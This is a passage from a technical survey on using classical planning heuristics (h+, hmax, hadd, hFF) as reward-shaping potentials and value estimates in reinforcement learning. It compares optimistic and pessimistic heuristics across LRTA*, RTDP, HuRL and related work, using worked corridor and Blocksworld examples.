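The table gives this limit for the corridor, with the agent starting in cell 2 as usual. The last column gives the length of an actual first run in which the agent breaks ties by preferring to press a button, then to go left.

| Starting estimate | Limit on first run | Actual first run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 9 |
| hmax | 52 | 13 |
| h+ | 19 | 9 |
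| h* | 9 | 9 |

Higher admissible estimates give a lower limit but not always a shorter run. The result with h = 0 depends on favourable tie-breaking. If the agent breaks ties in favour of walking instead, the run takes 13 steps. With h+, the run takes 9 steps however the agent breaks ties.

In 1995, Barto, Bradtke and Singh published real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which extends LRTA* to actions with uncertain outcomes by averaging over the possible next states. They proved that it converges for tasks with positive costs in which some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. If the starting estimates never exceed the true expected costs, repeated runs lead with probability 1 to optimal behaviour in every state that an optimal policy can reach from the start. The agent may never visit many of the other states.

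Koenig and Simmons (1996) examined how the reward and the initial values affect the first run of Q-learning in deterministic tasks. With a reward of 1 at the goal and initial values of 0, a greedy learner can need exponentially many steps to reach the goal for the first time. With a penalty for each step and initial values that are 0 or otherwise admissible, it needs at most a polynomial number of steps in the number of states.

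Suppose a row of 20 states leads to a goal. Each state has an action that moves the agent one place forward, and every state but the first also has an action that returns it to the start. An agent that chooses actions at random needs about 1.6 million steps on average to reach the goal. The calculation for LRTA* also applies to greedy Q-learning with the step penalty, γ = 1 and α = 1, except that the sum is over state-action pairs. If all values start at 0, the first run takes at most 609 steps.

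Shaping with the perfect potential −h* lowers the limit to 229. The limit stays above 20, the length of the shortest plan, because the learner still has to find out which of the two actions in a state is bad.

Delayed Q-learning is a PAC-MDP algorithm that doesn't build a model. Strehl and colleagues' bound for it grows with a similar sum, the total excess of U(s,a) over V*(s). A heuristic that is only slightly too optimistic everywhere therefore greatly lowers this bound, but may barely change the R-max bound.

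### Consistency and A*

Consistency is a stronger property than admissibility. With unit costs, it requires h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s') for every action from s to s'. This inequality is equivalent to the shaped step-penalty reward at γ = 1, −1 + h(s) − h(s'), never being positive. The equivalence also holds at any γ below 1 for φ = −h_γ, but not for φ = −h.

A*, the search algorithm that Betz and Helmert used, relies on the same change of costs. It always expands the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state from the start. Now give each action the reduced cost

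1 − h(s) + h(s'),

which is minus its shaped reward. Along any path from s₀ to s, the reduced costs add up to g(s) + h(s) − h(s₀). The last term is the same for every path, so ordering states by g + h is the same as ordering them by their total reduced cost. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, expands states in order of path cost and needs every cost to be at least 0. With a consistent heuristic, A* is therefore Dijkstra's algorithm run on the shaped costs, apart from how it breaks ties.

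In the corridor, h+ reduces the total cost of an optimal plan from 9 to 2, and hmax reduces it to 6. Dijkstra's algorithm may have to expand every state whose reduced cost from the start is below that total, so a better heuristic leaves fewer states to search. hadd produces negative reduced costs on the optimal plan that goes right first, so Dijkstra's guarantee no longer applies.

For a learner whose values start at 0, consistency means that no action can turn out better than its starting value. Trying a wasteful action lowers its value, and the greedy learner then turns to untried alternatives. Admissibility alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose four states in a row have true costs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and admissible estimates 3, 0, 1 and 0. The shaped rewards along the row are +2, −2 and 0. They add up to 0, as they should for a plan whose starting estimate is exact, but after the first step the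 learner's value for that action is misleadingly high.

Search programs can repair such drops by raising h(s') to h(s) − 1 whenever it is lower. The repaired value depends on the route to s' as well as on s', so it is no longer a potential function of the state and the invariance theorem does not apply. Neither h+ nor hmax needs this repair, because both are consistent.

### How much a good estimate can save

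*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper bound on regret, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with an optimal policy. The bound improves when the learner's estimate of the optimal value rules out parts of the task. This estimate, Ṽ, comes with a factor β such that βṼ is never below the optimal value V*, so βṼ serves as an optimistic potential. The algorithm scales the bonus for rarely tried actions by Ṽ and caps learned values at βṼ, instead of adding potential differences to the reward.

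An action is clearly bad if its reward plus the optimistic value of the next state is still below V*(s) by some margin. The agent soon stops choosing such actions, so it also stops visiting states that it can reach only through them. The main term of the regret bound depends on the number of remaining states. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the optimistic values rule out the left half, this term depends only on the right half. A smaller term still depends on the boundary between the halves, because the agent has to try the bad actions there often enough to reject them.

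The simulations by Gupta and colleagues fit this account. In three small mazes, the learner with both changes generally had the lowest regret, followed by the one that only cut off values. The gain over the unmodified algorithm was larger in a corridor with a useless second branch than in one with a single direction to explore. These tests favour the method because they used estimates made by multiplying each state's true optimal value by a separate random factor, whereas a planning heuristic's errors are systematic. In the corridor, for example, h+ omits the same walk back in a whole group of neighbouring states.

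*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process and Informativeness of Rewards* (Dai and Walter, 2019) gives a less encouraging result for agents that act forever and maximise their average reward per step. The loss at each step is the gap between the highest possible reward and the actual one. The maximum expected hitting cost is the smallest expected total loss for getting from one state to another, for the pair of states where that loss is largest. The regret bound of UCRL2, another optimistic algorithm, grows in proportion to this cost. Dai and Walter prove that potential-based shaping can at most halve or double the cost, provided that it is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum possible reward.

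The proof uses the fact that shaping leaves the total penalty for a round trip unchanged: a potential that lowers the penalty for going from s to s' raises the penalty for returning by the same amount. The larger of the two penalties is always at least half the total, so shaping can do no better than make them equal. In the paper's example, the agent loses 0.11 per step in one state and 0.10 in the other, and each attempt to switch succeeds with probability 0.05. Switching takes 20 attempts on average, so the expected penalties for the two journeys are 2.2 and 2.0. The best potential makes both 2.1, which lowers the larger penalty by less than 5%.

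This is consistent with the much larger savings in the first runs above, because those depend on reaching one particular goal, while the hitting cost is for the worst journey between any two states. Because the agent can't unpress a button, the hitting cost in the corridor is infinite unless a finished run returns the agent to the start. The theorem also requires the shaped rewards to stay within the original bounds. For the step penalty with a maximum reward of 0, the upper bound is the same as the consistency condition. Dai and Walter note that shaping may matter more for other algorithms or for discounted rewards.

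### Optimistic but unhelpful

An optimistic heuristic can still be inaccurate. The potential φ = 0 is optimistic for every step-penalty task but provides no guidance. hmax is also optimistic, but in the corridor it penalises the first two correct steps.

hmax also causes the detour in the 13-step run. After the agent has pressed one button in cell 0, the far button determines hmax. Pressing the second button leaves the estimate at 5 and earns −1, while walking away lowers it to 4 and earns 0. The agent walks to cell 2 before its updated estimates send it back to press the button it left behind. With h+, pressing earns 0 and walking away earns −1, so the agent finishes the job first.

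LRTA* recovers from the detour because it stores a separate estimate for each state and corrects that estimate when it leaves the state. In a neural network, an update for one state can lower another state's value below V* before the agent has tried the actions there, even if the heuristic was admissible. The guarantees for R-max, LRTA* and RTDP therefore do not apply to learners that use a network, such as the one used by Gehring and colleagues.

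## Overestimating heuristics and shorter learning horizons

The case for admissible heuristics depends on the learner revising its estimate of a state each time it visits that state. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) study a learner that cannot revise the heuristic, and conclude that the heuristic's estimates should err on the pessimistic side.

Cheng and colleagues object that ordinary shaping leaves the discount factor unchanged. With the perfect potential φ = V*, a learner needs to look only one step ahead. But at γ = 0.99 it still estimates sums of rewards over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, its effective horizon, and must learn from experience that the later shaped rewards of a good policy add up to 0. They also point out that the experience a learner needs grows at least with the square of the horizon.

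### Replacing the distant future

Their method, HuRL, changes both the reward and the discount factor. They write h for the heuristic, but it estimates value and not cost, so it corresponds to φ. The new reward and discount factor are

r + (1 − λ)γφ(s') and λγ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent maximises r + γφ(s') and looks no further than the next state.

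For values in between, collecting the terms of the discounted sum shows what the agent maximises. It is an average over look-aheads of different lengths, in which a look-ahead of n steps has weight (1 − λ)λ^(n−1) and the value

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)r_(n−1) + γ^n φ(s_n).

The agent adds up real rewards for n steps and uses the heuristic to estimate the rest. The average n is 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.95 gives an average of 20 steps.

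HuRL is closely related to ordinary shaping. Discounting the shaped reward r + γφ(s') − φ(s) by λγ instead of γ gives a task that differs from HuRL's only by λγφ(s') − φ(s). This is a potential-based term for the new discount factor, so both tasks have the same optimal policies. Those policies may not be optimal in the original task, because the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel when the shaping term uses γ but the return is discounted by λγ. Cheng and colleagues prefer their version because it keeps values within the original range if the heuristic lies in that range.

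During training, the agent still collects full-length runs in the original task, and only the updates use the changed reward and discount. The underlying algorithm must learn good actions in every state the agent visits. At λ = 0, an algorithm that optimized only the return from the starting state would learn only a good first action. Q-learning and other methods that can learn from any experience avoid this problem. HuRL raises λ towards 1 as experience accumulates, so a poor heuristic eventually loses its influence.

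### Regret and bias

For any policy π, Cheng and colleagues split the loss V* − V^π at the starting state into regret and bias. Regret measures how badly π does in HuRL's task, as the discounted sum, along the agent's runs, of the value lost to actions that are suboptimal in that task. A shorter horizon makes regret easier to reduce. Bias is the loss that remains even if the agent solves HuRL's task perfectly, because that task differs from the original one.

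Write Ṽ* for the optimal value in HuRL's task. The bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two terms:

- the total of V*(s) − φ(s) over the states on an optimal policy's path, discounted by λγ per step;
- the total of φ(s) − Ṽ*(s) over the states on the agent's own path, discounted by γ per step.

The first term penalises a heuristic that is too pessimistic at states the best policy visits, and the second penalises one that is too optimistic at states the agent visits. Because of the discount factors, the same error increases the bound more through the second term. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an error of 1 at every state on the path adds about 0.9 to the bound through the first term and 9.9 through the second. The second term is also hard to control in advance because the agent's path changes during learning.

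A simpler bound uses only the largest error. If φ plus some constant is within ε of V* everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². This bound is too loose to be much use in practice. For the same γ and λ, ε = 1 gives a bound of 119, while the largest possible loss with rewards between 0 and 1 is 100.

### Improvable heuristics

Cheng and colleagues remove the second term by restricting the heuristic. They call φ improvable if in every state some action satisfies

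r + γφ(s') ≥ φ(s),

where φ(s') is an average if the outcome is uncertain. Looking one step ahead then never reveals that the estimate was too high. In HuRL's task, an agent that keeps taking such actions collects at least φ(s), because (1 − λ)γφ(s') and λγφ(s') add up to γφ(s'). So φ ≤ Ṽ*, and the second term is never positive.

It also follows that an optimal policy for HuRL's task has a value of at least φ(s) in the original task, for any λ. With a poor improvable heuristic, a perfect learner can miss a better policy, but the policy it finds will still have at least the value the heuristic estimates.

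The value function of any fixed policy is improvable, because the policy's own action satisfies the condition with equality. Cheng and colleagues also show that pessimistic methods for learning from recorded data can produce improvable heuristics. These methods assign low values to actions the data does not cover.

Improvability alone does not make a heuristic useful, as a ten-state chain example in the HuRL paper shows. The example uses the value functions of two policies, one random and one short-sighted, as heuristics. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as V* does. Although both heuristics are improvable, HuRL found the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 only with the random policy's values.

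### Improvability as a planner would state it

With the step-penalty reward and φ = −h_γ, the condition becomes that some action leads to a state s' with h(s') ≤ h(s) − 1, provided the estimates are finite. With other action costs and no discounting, some action must lower the estimate by at least that action's cost.

Consistency caps the shaped reward of every action at 0, whereas improvability requires only that at least one action in each state has a shaped reward of 0 or more.

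An agent that follows such actions reaches the goal in at most h(s) steps, because each action lowers the estimate by at least 1 and the estimate cannot drop below 0. An improvable cost estimate is therefore never below h*, so its potential is pessimistic. However, a pessimistic estimate is not always improvable. An estimate of 100 in every unfinished state of the corridor is pessimistic, but no action in cell 2 lowers it.

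h+ fails the test at the start of the corridor, in cell 2, where it is 7 and stays at 7 whichever way the agent steps. hadd passes there because a step left lowers it from 9 to 8. But hadd fails in cell 2 when one left-hand button has been pressed. Its value there is 6 and stays at 6 after a step in either direction, while the true cost is 8.

Of the 35 unfinished states, h+ fails in nine and hadd in six, exactly the states in which each underestimates the true cost. hmax fails in four but underestimates in 20, because the steps that lower it often lead to a state from which no step lowers it further. A single failure is enough to lose the guarantee, so the number of failures does not measure a heuristic's quality.

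The heuristic hadd passes the test while no button is pressed because its value in those states happens to equal the cost of a fixed policy that clears the left end first and then walks to the right. That policy's cost would pass the test in every state, but computing it means simulating a complete solution from each state, and anyone who can do that already has a working policy. The learner's job is then to improve on that policy, which fits the name of the condition.

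### Inadmissible does not mean pessimistic

Cheng and colleagues rightly warn that pessimism and admissibility are opposites, but their conclusion that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for policy learning is too broad for planning. A heuristic is inadmissible if it exceeds the true cost in at least one state, but it is pessimistic only if it does not fall below the true cost in any state.

hadd is inadmissible and still underestimates the cost in six states of the corridor. hFF underestimates it at the start and overestimates it in the lamp-lighting task. So neither has the guarantee that admissible heuristics give to optimistic learners, and neither has the one that improvable heuristics give to HuRL. Both may work well in a particular domain, but someone has to test that.

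Pessimism is not valuable by itself either, because what matters is how the heuristic's estimates differ between states. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the heuristic in every state, goals included, changes neither the regret nor the bias. With γ below 1, a large enough reduction makes any bounded heuristic improvable. For h+ in the corridor at γ = 0.99, the reduction would have to be about 94, which is large given that no value in the task is below −100. It would change neither the agent's behaviour nor the bound, since the first term of the bound would grow by exactly as much as the second would fall.

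In the corridor, estimates that are too high in the wrong places also do harm. Suppose again that the agent starts in cell 3, where the best plan goes right first and takes 8 actions instead of 10. The table shows the number of actions taken plus the hadd estimate of those remaining, without discounting.

| Look-ahead | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | 12 |
| 2 steps | 10 | 12 |
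| 3 steps | 10 | 11 |
| 4 steps | 10 | 10 |
| 5 steps | 10 | 9 |
| 6 or more | 10 | 8 |

At λ = 0 only the first row counts, and the agent goes left. The cost of going right first, averaged with HuRL's weights, is 12 − λ² − λ³ − λ⁴ − λ⁵, which drops below 10 once λ exceeds about 0.81. The average look-ahead is then more than five steps, in a task that takes eight. hadd passes the improvability test in every state on both routes, so the problem comes entirely from the first term of the bound.

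h+ does better here, although it fails the test. Going right first costs 8 at every look-ahead, and going left first costs 8, 9 and then 10, so any λ above 0 leads to the shorter plan. Improvability is a sufficient condition for a small second term and not a necessary one.

### Why one learner needs optimism and the other does not

hmax makes the disagreement with the previous results concrete. It is 3 in cell 2 while no button is pressed, 4 in cells 1 and 3, and 5 at the ends. A HuRL agent with λ = 0 steps from cell 2 to cell 1 or 3 because it has no other choice. It then compares 1 + 5 for going on with 1 + 3 for going back, and goes back. It repeats this forever, even after it has learned HuRL's task perfectly.

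LRTA* started from the same estimates and still reached the goal in 13 steps. LRTA* and R-max favor states with high values, and visiting a state corrects its value if it was too high. In HuRL, the heuristic is part of the reward, so the agent receives the same heuristic reward each time it visits cell 2, until λ rises.

The recommendations therefore apply to different uses of a heuristic. If the heuristic sets initial values that experience will replace, it should be optimistic so that the learner does not overlook a better route. If it estimates the rewards beyond a shortened horizon, it should not be too high in states where the agent might settle. Ordinary shaping with a fixed potential falls under the first use, because for a tabular learner it amounts to setting the initial values and does not change the horizon.

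A learner could start with a small λ and raise it to 1, moving from one use to the other. But it would have spent its early training on whatever the heuristic favoured, and HuRL's theory does not guarantee that it will have tried the alternatives. Whether it has depends on how the underlying algorithm explores.

### Experiments on robot control and games

In their 2021 experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns a policy and action values together. The experiments included no planning tasks. They repeated each final test with 30 random seeds.

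In one task, with a reward much like the step penalty, a robot arm received −1 at every step until it reached a target. The engineered heuristic was the reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, no value in this task can be below −10, so the heuristic was pessimistic whenever the distance exceeded 0.09. SAC struggled with both the original reward and ordinary shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster.

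The other four tasks, three of walking or running and one of swimming, already had dense rewards. For these, the heuristic was a neural network that Cheng and colleagues trained to predict returns, using about 500,000 recorded steps from 50 policies saved during earlier SAC training. HuRL learned faster than SAC, though only slightly for the running robot HalfCheetah, and it may have settled on a worse final policy for the swimming robot. This comparison leaves out the experience used to build the heuristic.

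Ordinary shaping did worse than the original reward. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive, and because it doesn't shorten the learner's horizon. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The researchers also tuned the learning rates for SAC with the original reward and used the same rates for every other method, which may have put shaping at a disadvantage. The result is weak evidence against shaping in general and no evidence about −h_γ, whose scale matches the step penalty.

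There is better evidence that the shorter horizon and the heuristic both mattered. For the one-legged robot Hopper, the best setting kept λ near 0.95 throughout, which cut the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20, and performance fell with λ above 0.98. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic did not improve on SAC with the same pre-trained policy.

In three of the five tasks, the tuned schedule left λ almost constant, at 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99. Those agents never returned to the original task, so the argument that HuRL eventually removes the heuristic's bias does not explain their results.

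No experiment shows that pessimism helps. Cheng and colleagues tried a pessimistic variant that gave unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data. It did slightly better than the plain heuristic for HalfCheetah and worse for the humanoid and swimming robots. The variant didn't meet the conditions of their theorem, so its results don't refute the theory either.

They also tested HuRL with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, using the same settings for all games. HuRL improved learning in half of them and made little difference in most of the rest.

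### Later work on long horizons

Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, apply the same change of reward and discount to offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their λ is the weight on the heuristic, which reverses HuRL's convention. The heuristic is the return that each recorded run achieved, and two of their three designs use a larger λ for better runs. Adding this method to four existing algorithms improved performance by 9% on average over 27 datasets. Geng and colleagues needed a new analysis because HuRL's theory relies on collecting new data with the learned policy.

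Long horizons are still a problem for reinforcement learning. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports that when a learner updates each value from the next state's estimate, its error grows sharply with the horizon. Adding up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate shortens the chain of updates, but in those tests learning diverged when any of the data was corrupted. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examines similar multi-step updates and policies that set intermediate goals, but uses no heuristic. A planner's estimate comes from the symbolic model, so corrupted data would not affect it, but it has errors of its own.

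Two works from 2025 are closer to planning. In one of them, *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) learn a cost estimate by running a short search from each state. The new estimate is the lowest path cost to the edge of the search plus the current estimate there. As in HuRL, an estimate stands in for everything beyond a limited look-ahead, but here the learner keeps revising it.

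Brugnara and colleagues used a planner's heuristic in this role by applying hFF at the point where a training run is cut off. They applied it only after 100 or more events, whereas HuRL mixes the heuristic into every step. This may be one reason hFF had so little effect on coverage.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) deals with poor guidance by requiring the learned policy to do better on the true task than a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. Its heuristics are hand-written dense rewards, not estimates of value. In simulated robot tasks, this worked even with rewards written by non-experts, on which PPO often failed. The requirement resembles the guarantee of an improvable heuristic, but the training method enforces it, so the heuristic need not satisfy any condition. None of these later works tests hadd or hFF in HuRL's formula, so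 it is still unknown how much a shorter horizon would help with a planner's estimates.

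## How a heuristic directs exploration and where it misleads

Before a shaped agent has learned anything, its residual R is near 0, so only the heuristic guides its choices. If the agent can predict where its actions lead, it favours those that lower the heuristic's estimate. Gehring and colleagues call this untrained agent a good baseline that quickly reaches a goal in each training episode, but this is only true where lowering the estimate at each step leads to a goal.

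### The first steps in the corridor

Gehring and colleagues turn action values into probabilities with a softmax, so the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). When the temperature τ is near 0, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and when τ is very high, it chooses almost uniformly at random.

With γ = 1 and R = 0, Q(s,a) is −1 − h(s'). At the start of the corridor, hadd is 8 after a step left and 10 after a step right. At τ = 1 the agent therefore steps left with probability

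e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.88.

The estimate on both sides is 7 with h+ and 4 with hmax, so each direction has probability 0.5 with either heuristic. The table is for an agent that doesn't learn as it acts, and the last column gives the average number of actions before it presses any button. The minimum is 3.

| Estimate | Steps left from cell 2 | Steps left from cell 1 | Presses a button in cell 0 | Actions to first press |
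|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (random choice) | 50% | 50% | 67% | 7.9 |
| hmax | 50% | 12% | 42% | 50 |
| h+ | 50% | 50% | 84% | 6.1 |
| hadd | 88% | 88% | 94% | 3.7 |

hmax is far worse than no heuristic, because it is lowest in the middle of the corridor and the agent keeps returning there. h+ gives no direction until the agent stands next to a button. hadd is the most useful from this start, because its double counting of the walk to cell 0 breaks the tie between two equally good directions. From cell 3, where going right is shorter, the same error sends the agent left 88% of the time.

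The gaps grow as the corridor gets longer. In a corridor of 41 cells, an agent starting in the middle and using h+ would wander at random and need 400 steps on average to reach either end. With hadd, it would need about 26.

Discounting shrinks the differences between estimates, so it weakens these preferences unless the temperature falls too. With φ = −h_γ and γ = 0.9, the probability of stepping left from the start drops from 88% to 68%.

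### Benches, local minima and dead ends

In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011; first published in 2005), Hoffmann analysed the shapes h+ takes in 30 benchmark domains. He calls a state an exit if one action from it lowers the estimate. A plateau is a region of states with the same estimate, all reachable from one another. A plateau is a bench if some of its states are not exits but the agent can get from it to an exit without changing the estimate. It is a local minimum if every route to an exit first changes the estimate, or if no exit is reachable. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest exit with the same estimate, including any steps that raise the estimate along the way.

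With no button pressed, the corridor's five cells form a bench under h+, with exits at the two ends. Under hmax, cell 2 is a local minimum with an exit distance of 5. The agent has to walk to the right-hand end, press the button and come back to cell 2 before a step left lowers the estimate below 3.

Hoffmann asked whether the largest exit distance in a domain has a fixed limit, however large the task. The domains fall into four groups:

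| Shape under h+ | Domains |
|---|---|
| Exits always within a fixed distance | Logistics, Ferry, Gripper, Satellite, Zenotravel, Tireworld, Schedule, Movie, Simple-Tsp, Dining-Philosophers, two versions of Miconic |
| No local minima, but benches of unlimited size | Hanoi, Grid, Fridge, Briefcaseworld, Blocksworld without a robot arm |
| Local minima with unlimited exit distance | Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Pipesworld, PSR, Optical-Telegraph |
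| Dead ends with finite estimates | Mystery, Mprime, Airport, Freecell, Assembly, a third version of Miconic |

The first group matters most for FF, which searches breadth-first until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there and starts again. If exits are always within a fixed distance, each of these searches takes polynomial time. A softmax agent benefits for a similar reason, because it has a fair chance of reaching an exit at random when the exit is only one or two steps away. In Gripper and Logistics, an exit from a bench is never more than one step away, and neither domain has local minima.

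One of Hoffmann's proofs explains why local minima are absent from so many domains. Suppose action a starts both a shortest real plan and a shortest relaxed plan from s, and some other action undoes a. After the agent takes a, replacing a with the undoing action gives a relaxed plan of the same length, because the undoing action restores whatever a deleted. So h+ does not rise. If this holds at every step to the goal, h+ never rises along at least one route. The corridor satisfies the condition, since the agent can reverse every move and pressing a button deletes nothing.

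The condition fails when the relaxed plan takes a shortcut that the real problem doesn't allow. In Hoffmann's example, block B stands on block A, the robot arm holds block C, and the goal is to have B on the table with C on top of it. The relaxed plan puts C on B and then moves B to the table, because stacking C does not delete the fact that B is clear. This takes three actions, so h+ = 3. In the real problem, the arm must first put C down on the table, which raises h+ to 4. Stacking C on B leaves h+ at 3, but the only possible next action is to take C off again. An untrained softmax agent stacks C on B 73% of the time.

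Planners use hFF because h+ takes too long to compute, so the analysis is only useful if hFF has a similar shape. Hoffmann checked this by sampling states in 20 of the domains, 13 of which have no local minima under h+. In 11 of the 13, he found almost no states from which every route to the goal involved an increase in hFF. The exceptions were Grid, where up to 62% of sampled states were of this kind, and Hanoi, where nearly all were in the larger tasks. The results do not apply to hadd, which gives different values even where h+ and hFF agree.

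Hoffmann's analysis covers six of the eight domains on which Gehring and colleagues trained agents. Five are in the easiest group, and the sixth is Blocksworld with an arm. None of the six has dead ends to which the heuristic assigns a finite estimate, so experiments on them cannot show how a shaped agent handles such dead ends.

Even a crude potential might do well in the easiest group. Hoffmann observes that counting the unsatisfied goals also puts a fixed limit on how far the search must look ahead in all twelve of these domains, though the limit can be much higher. In Logistics, delivering one more package can take 12 steps, while FF with h+ never has to look more than two steps ahead.

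*Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) presents TorchLight, a tool that predicts such shapes from the task description. It can also identify which action effects cause the trouble. Someone choosing a potential could run it before spending hours on training.

### A dead end that looks like the start

In Mystery, a truck uses fuel stored at each place it leaves, and no action replaces that fuel. A small example shows why the relaxation does not capture this danger. A truck is at a depot with two parcels on board, one for each of two customers. Roads connect the depot to each customer, but not the customers to each other. The depot has two units of fuel, and each departure from it uses one. There is plenty of fuel at the customers' locations.

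The real plan has five actions: drive to one customer, unload, return, drive to the other and unload. The relaxed plan doesn't need the return, so h+ = 4. If the truck drives to a customer and comes back without unloading, it has one unit left but needs two. The relaxation lets it reuse that unit, so h+ is still 4, and this dead end has the same potential as the start state.

With γ = 0.99, the potential −h_γ is −3.9 in both states, but the true value of the dead end is −100, so the residual has to make up the remaining −96. Recognised dead ends don't have this problem, because their infinite estimates already give them a potential of −1/(1 − γ) = −100.

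In this example the next departure uses the last unit of fuel, and the estimate becomes infinite because even the relaxed truck can't reach the other customer. With ten customers, ten units of fuel and one wasted trip, the truck can make eight more deliveries before this happens, and each earns the same shaped rewards as in a successful run. A learner with a table of values would have to correct more than 1,000 depot states, one for each set of parcels delivered so far, before the state after the wasted trip had its true value. A network might learn a general rule about fuel much sooner, but the potential doesn't help it do so.

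Airport has a different kind of hidden dead end. Two planes can block each other on a taxiway, but in the relaxed plan they pass through each other. hFF misses these dead ends too. Hoffmann and Nebel designed FF to start again with a complete search method when its greedy search fails because of dead ends. A learning agent has to wait for its run to end, then avoid the same mistake in the next one.

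### What it costs to learn a way out

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a misleading region only slows learning, as long as the agent keeps exploring. The delay depends on how many times the agent must visit the region before the residual offsets its falsely high potential.

In Hoffmann's three-block example, the goal is 5 actions away with C in the arm, 4 after putting C down and 6 after stacking it on B. A greedy agent stacks C because h+ is 3 after stacking and 4 after putting it down. If the agent updates each estimate fully, as LRTA* does, it raises the first state's estimate from 3 to 4 and the stacked state's from 3 to 5. On its second attempt it puts C down, having wasted two actions.

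Most learners move their estimates only part of the way at each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first loop raises both estimates by only about 0.1, and the agent needs ten loops, or 20 wasted actions, before the stacked state looks worse than the alternative. The residual there is then −1.07, which is enough to change the agent's choice even though the correct value is −3. In general, when the misleading state looks better by D, a two-state trap like this one takes about D/α loops to escape for a small learning rate α.

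Hoffmann extends the example to a larger and much worse trap, a stack of n blocks that the agent must rebuild in the same order on top of another block. The agent has to take the whole stack apart before h+ can fall below its starting value, and h+ rises while it does so.

Sturtevant and Bulitko (2016), in *Scrubbing During Learning In Real-time Heuristic Search*, studied how this effort grows for agents like LRTA*. With unit costs, reversible moves and a consistent heuristic, each step raises one estimate by at most 2, so the number of steps is at least half the total correction the agent must make. On an open two-dimensional map, the number of states within distance r grows as r², but the total correction grows as r³ if the heuristic is sufficiently inaccurate and tie-breaking is unlucky. Doubling the radius then gives four times as many states and about eight times as many steps, so the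 average number of visits per state roughly doubles.

The number of moves an agent needs depends heavily on luck in how ties are broken. In one of Sturtevant and Bulitko's examples, an agent crosses a row of ten states in nine moves because every tie breaks in its favor. In a row of 13 states where ties break against it, the agent needs 20. Their lower limit applies to agents that look one step ahead and correct one state at a time. A network that corrects many similar states at once may avoid this limit, or it may make good estimates elsewhere worse.

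### When the model is wrong or simplified

The invariance theorem also covers a heuristic computed from a faulty model, as long as the shaping formula uses the states that the agent visits. But such a heuristic guides the agent less well, and it sometimes loses the properties that justified using it.

Suppose the left-hand buttons in the corridor work only after the agent has pressed the right-hand one, and the model lacks this precondition. Going right first still takes nine actions, but an agent following hadd still goes left. Under the model, pressing a button in cell 0 should lower hadd from 7 to 6. Nothing actually happens, so the shaped reward is −1 instead of the predicted 0.

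A learner that stores a value for each action will lower the value of pressing and eventually move on. But an agent that stores only state values and uses the model to choose actions never arrives in the predicted state, so it never corrects that state's value. If such an agent is greedy, it keeps pressing forever. If it uses softmax at temperature 1, it leaves after about 15 useless presses on average. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns rewards and not the agent's predictions.

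The effect of a modelling error also depends on whether the model omits a real precondition or adds a false one. Omitting a precondition makes the modelled task easier, so a heuristic that is admissible for the model remains admissible for the real task, and an infinite estimate still proves a dead end. Adding a false precondition can make a solvable state look like a dead end. With a bounded potential, the agent can still discover by exploring that the state is solvable. If the training program ends every run at an infinite estimate, as in the stricter option that Brugnara and colleagues describe, the agent can never discover a goal beyond that state.

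Classical heuristics assume that each action has one result, so random outcomes require another simplification. In *SAP Speaks PDDL*, Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2014) adapted FF to compose business processes from a model of 404 kinds of business objects, in which some actions have several possible outcomes. They computed the heuristic as if the planner could choose the outcome. Running times were satisfactory in the vast majority of cases, so this optimistic simplification can still guide a search well, although the work did not involve reinforcement learning.

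Assuming each action's best outcome keeps admissible estimates optimistic but ignores risk. For example, a risky action might reach the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise change nothing, while a reliable route takes three actions. Repeating the risky action until it succeeds takes ten actions on average, but the heuristic's estimate is one. An agent that knows the probabilities and starts with h = 1 estimates 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 actions for the risky choice. After one failure and an update, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. After a second failure it rises to 3.44, which is worse than 3, so the agent tries the risky action at most twice before taking the reliable route.

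A heuristic that assumes the good outcome does more damage when failure is permanent, because it does not reflect that risk before the first try. In the SAP model, some outcomes prevent the object from ever being processed successfully, and repeating an action such as a consistency check does not produce an independent outcome.

Hidden information causes a similar loss. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) uses simulated runs to estimate how good a situation is for agents that see only part of the state. Its first heuristic, a version of hadd that adds up the rounds in which the goal facts first appear, picks actions for one sampled state at a time. Every fact is known in that state, so looking for information seems pointless. If a prize is behind one of two doors, the heuristic measures the distance to the right door and gives no value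 to checking which door that is.

Blumenthal and Shani's second heuristic considers a set of possible states together. It allows an action only if its preconditions hold in all of them, and uses observations to rule states out. They found it much better informed in tasks that require complex information gathering. It takes more computation, because the program computes the relaxation for many states at once.

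### Computing cost and the case for planning

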